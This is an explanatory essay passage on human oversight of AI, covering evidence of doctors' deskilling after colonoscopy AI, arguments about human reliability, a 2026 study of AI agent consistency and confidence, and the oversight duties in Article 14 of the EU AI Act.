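Experts who serve as a fallback for AI may also become worse at the work after handing part of it to AI. The best-known evidence is a 2025 study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish colonoscopy centres. Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced detection software with those done without AI in the three months after. Sánchez reports that the share of patients in whom the doctors found an adenoma fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), and knows of no other direct evidence on the question.

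Treating all 1,443 examinations as unrelated gives a 95% interval of 1.6 to 10.5 for the drop of 6 percentage points. But 19 doctors performed them, and the results of one doctor's patients tend to be alike, so the real uncertainty may be larger. The study also had no comparison group of centres without the software, so the rate could have fallen for other reasons, such as healthier patients in the later period, the season or the workload. After the researchers adjusted for other factors, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower, but adjustment can only remove differences that appear in the records.

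Even if AI caused the drop, the doctors may have kept their skill but got used to waiting for the software's marks, and so searched less carefully when there were none. That habit could disappear after a few weeks of working without AI, whereas lost skill would need retraining. To tell the two apart, a hospital could randomly choose which doctors get the software, then test all of them without it at intervals.

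The finding matters more for patients whose doctor is working without the software than for those whose doctor is using it. In the trial with 685 patients, AI raised detection by 14 points, more than twice the drop in the Polish study. But doctors are the fallback, so they have to perform well when the software is down or misses something. One observational study is too little evidence to keep useful software out of clinics, but it is a good reason to check regularly how well doctors perform without it.

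### The case that people are very reliable

Experts have looked like a weak safeguard so far, but *Humans are very reliable agents* (alyssavance, 2022) argues the opposite. The United States has about one traffic death per 100 million miles driven. If a driver makes 100 decisions per mile, that is about one fatal mistake per 10 billion decisions. Similar estimates for surgery, flying and handling guns give tiny failure rates. The post argues that ordinary AI tests measure average performance, while dangerous work requires people and machines to avoid rare disasters. By that standard, the best AI models of the time were several orders of magnitude worse than people.

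The figure of one in 10 billion greatly understates how often individual drivers make bad decisions, because few bad decisions are fatal. A driver who drifts out of lane can steer back, and other drivers can brake. If drivers made one bad decision in every thousand, there would be 10 million bad decisions for every death. The estimate reflects the combined effect of drivers, cars, roads, laws and other road users.

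Several commenters on the post made a related objection. Bucky wrote that if people weren't reliable at the tasks they now do reliably, those tasks wouldn't exist or would have looser standards. Another, dadadarren, added that jobs have developed around the mistakes people tend to make, so an AI system that makes different mistakes will look worse in the same job. A third pointed out that surgery used to be much deadlier, and that it took many years of better tools, training and procedures to make it safe.

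A commenter called JBlack replied that this doesn't matter when deciding whether to replace people with AI. JBlack argued that if people are more reliable within the existing system of training and procedures, and AI can't use that system, employers shouldn't replace them. That is a fair reply for driving or surgery. It also fits Chatziathanasiou's warning that evidence of human error can make software's risks seem smaller than they are.

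But the argument doesn't carry over to people who check AI. Safe surgery depends on rules and colleagues that took generations to develop, and reviewing AI output is too new a job to have developed similar supports. Reviewers also have to watch for rare errors in output that is usually right. Mammogram readers manage something similar in batches of up to half an hour, but the readers in the British study found far fewer of the missed cancers with AI prompts. An employer would have to build the supports that other dangerous jobs already have, for instance by slipping known errors into reviewers' work and telling them afterwards which ones they missed.

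### How repeatable AI systems are

Experts often change their minds about the same case, which raises the question of whether AI is more consistent. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic as agents, meaning AI systems that carry out tasks in several steps using tools such as a web browser. The tasks were 165 general research questions and 26 customer service requests, and each model attempted every task five times under the same conditions.

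If a model succeeds at a task with probability p, its consistency on that task is (2p − 1)². A model that always succeeds or always fails gets 1, and one that succeeds half the time gets 0. A model that succeeds 80% of the time gets 0.36, and two of its attempts have the same result 68% of the time. Rabanser and colleagues found only modest consistency in every model they tested, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Over two years of new releases, accuracy rose much more than overall reliability, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

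By the same formula, the typical American radiologist, who reversed 21% of verdicts on repeated mammograms, would have a consistency of 1 − 2 × 0.21 = 0.58, and the readers of spinal X-rays, who reversed 13%, would have 0.74. This doesn't mean that people are more consistent than AI, because the radiologists chose between two verdicts on one image, while the agents had to complete many steps, any of which could go wrong.

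Average accuracy can hide how erratic a system is. The essay *AI's Reliability Gap* quotes results for OpenAI's models on two tests that repeat each task. On a test of tax work, GPT-5.5 Pro succeeded in about 78% of attempts but completed only about 29% of tasks correctly five times out of five. This is the result we would expect if every task had the same 78% chance of success each time (0.78⁵ ≈ 0.29), but the match is not evidence of that if the 29% was itself calculated this way. On a test of banking support, GPT-5.5 succeeded in only about 37% of attempts but completed about 21% of tasks four times out of four. If every task had the same 37% chance of success each time, that figure would be about 2%, so the model mostly succeeded repeatedly on some tasks and failed repeatedly on others.

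Errors that a model makes only some of the time are easier to catch than errors it makes every time. If a model answers a question with two possible answers correctly 80% of the time, a second attempt will contradict 80% of its wrong answers and 20% of its right ones. A company could send only the contradictions to a human reviewer. This doesn't catch errors that the model makes every time, because the second attempt repeats them.

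It would help most if AI systems flagged the tasks they were likely to get wrong, so that a person could take them over. Rabanser and colleagues had each model rate its confidence after every task. Newer models' stated confidence matched their overall success rate better. On the customer service tasks, newer models were also better at giving their successes higher confidence than their failures. On the research questions, they had not clearly improved at this, and some of the newest had got worse. Using a model's stated confidence to choose cases for human review is therefore still risky for open-ended work.

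The study covers only two sets of tasks, with one agent setup for each, so other setups might be more reliable. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that an agent needs to be more reliable when it acts alone than when a person approves its work. They think programmers could adopt AI assistants that make mistakes because people review the output. That is plausible for code, which a programmer can run and test. But someone reviewing a diagnosis or a parole decision often cannot quickly check whether the AI is right.

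### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers to design "high-risk" AI systems, such as many of those used in hiring, credit and the courts, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, ignore or reverse its decisions, and stop it. For most systems that identify people from a distance by their faces or other physical features, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

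The article also requires that overseers be able to stay aware of automation bias. But bad advice still harmed the reasoning of physicians who had taken a course on AI, so awareness is probably a weak protection. The article doesn't set a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch, or require evidence that they improve results. A company could therefore meet these requirements with a reviewer who corrects 30% of the system's errors and makes the overall results worse. A separate article requires organisations that use such systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. This should help, but that article doesn't set a test of their performance either.

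None of this applies yet. The main duties for high-risk systems were due to begin in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that came into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). Article 14 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as those in hiring or the courts, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already come under EU safety rules.
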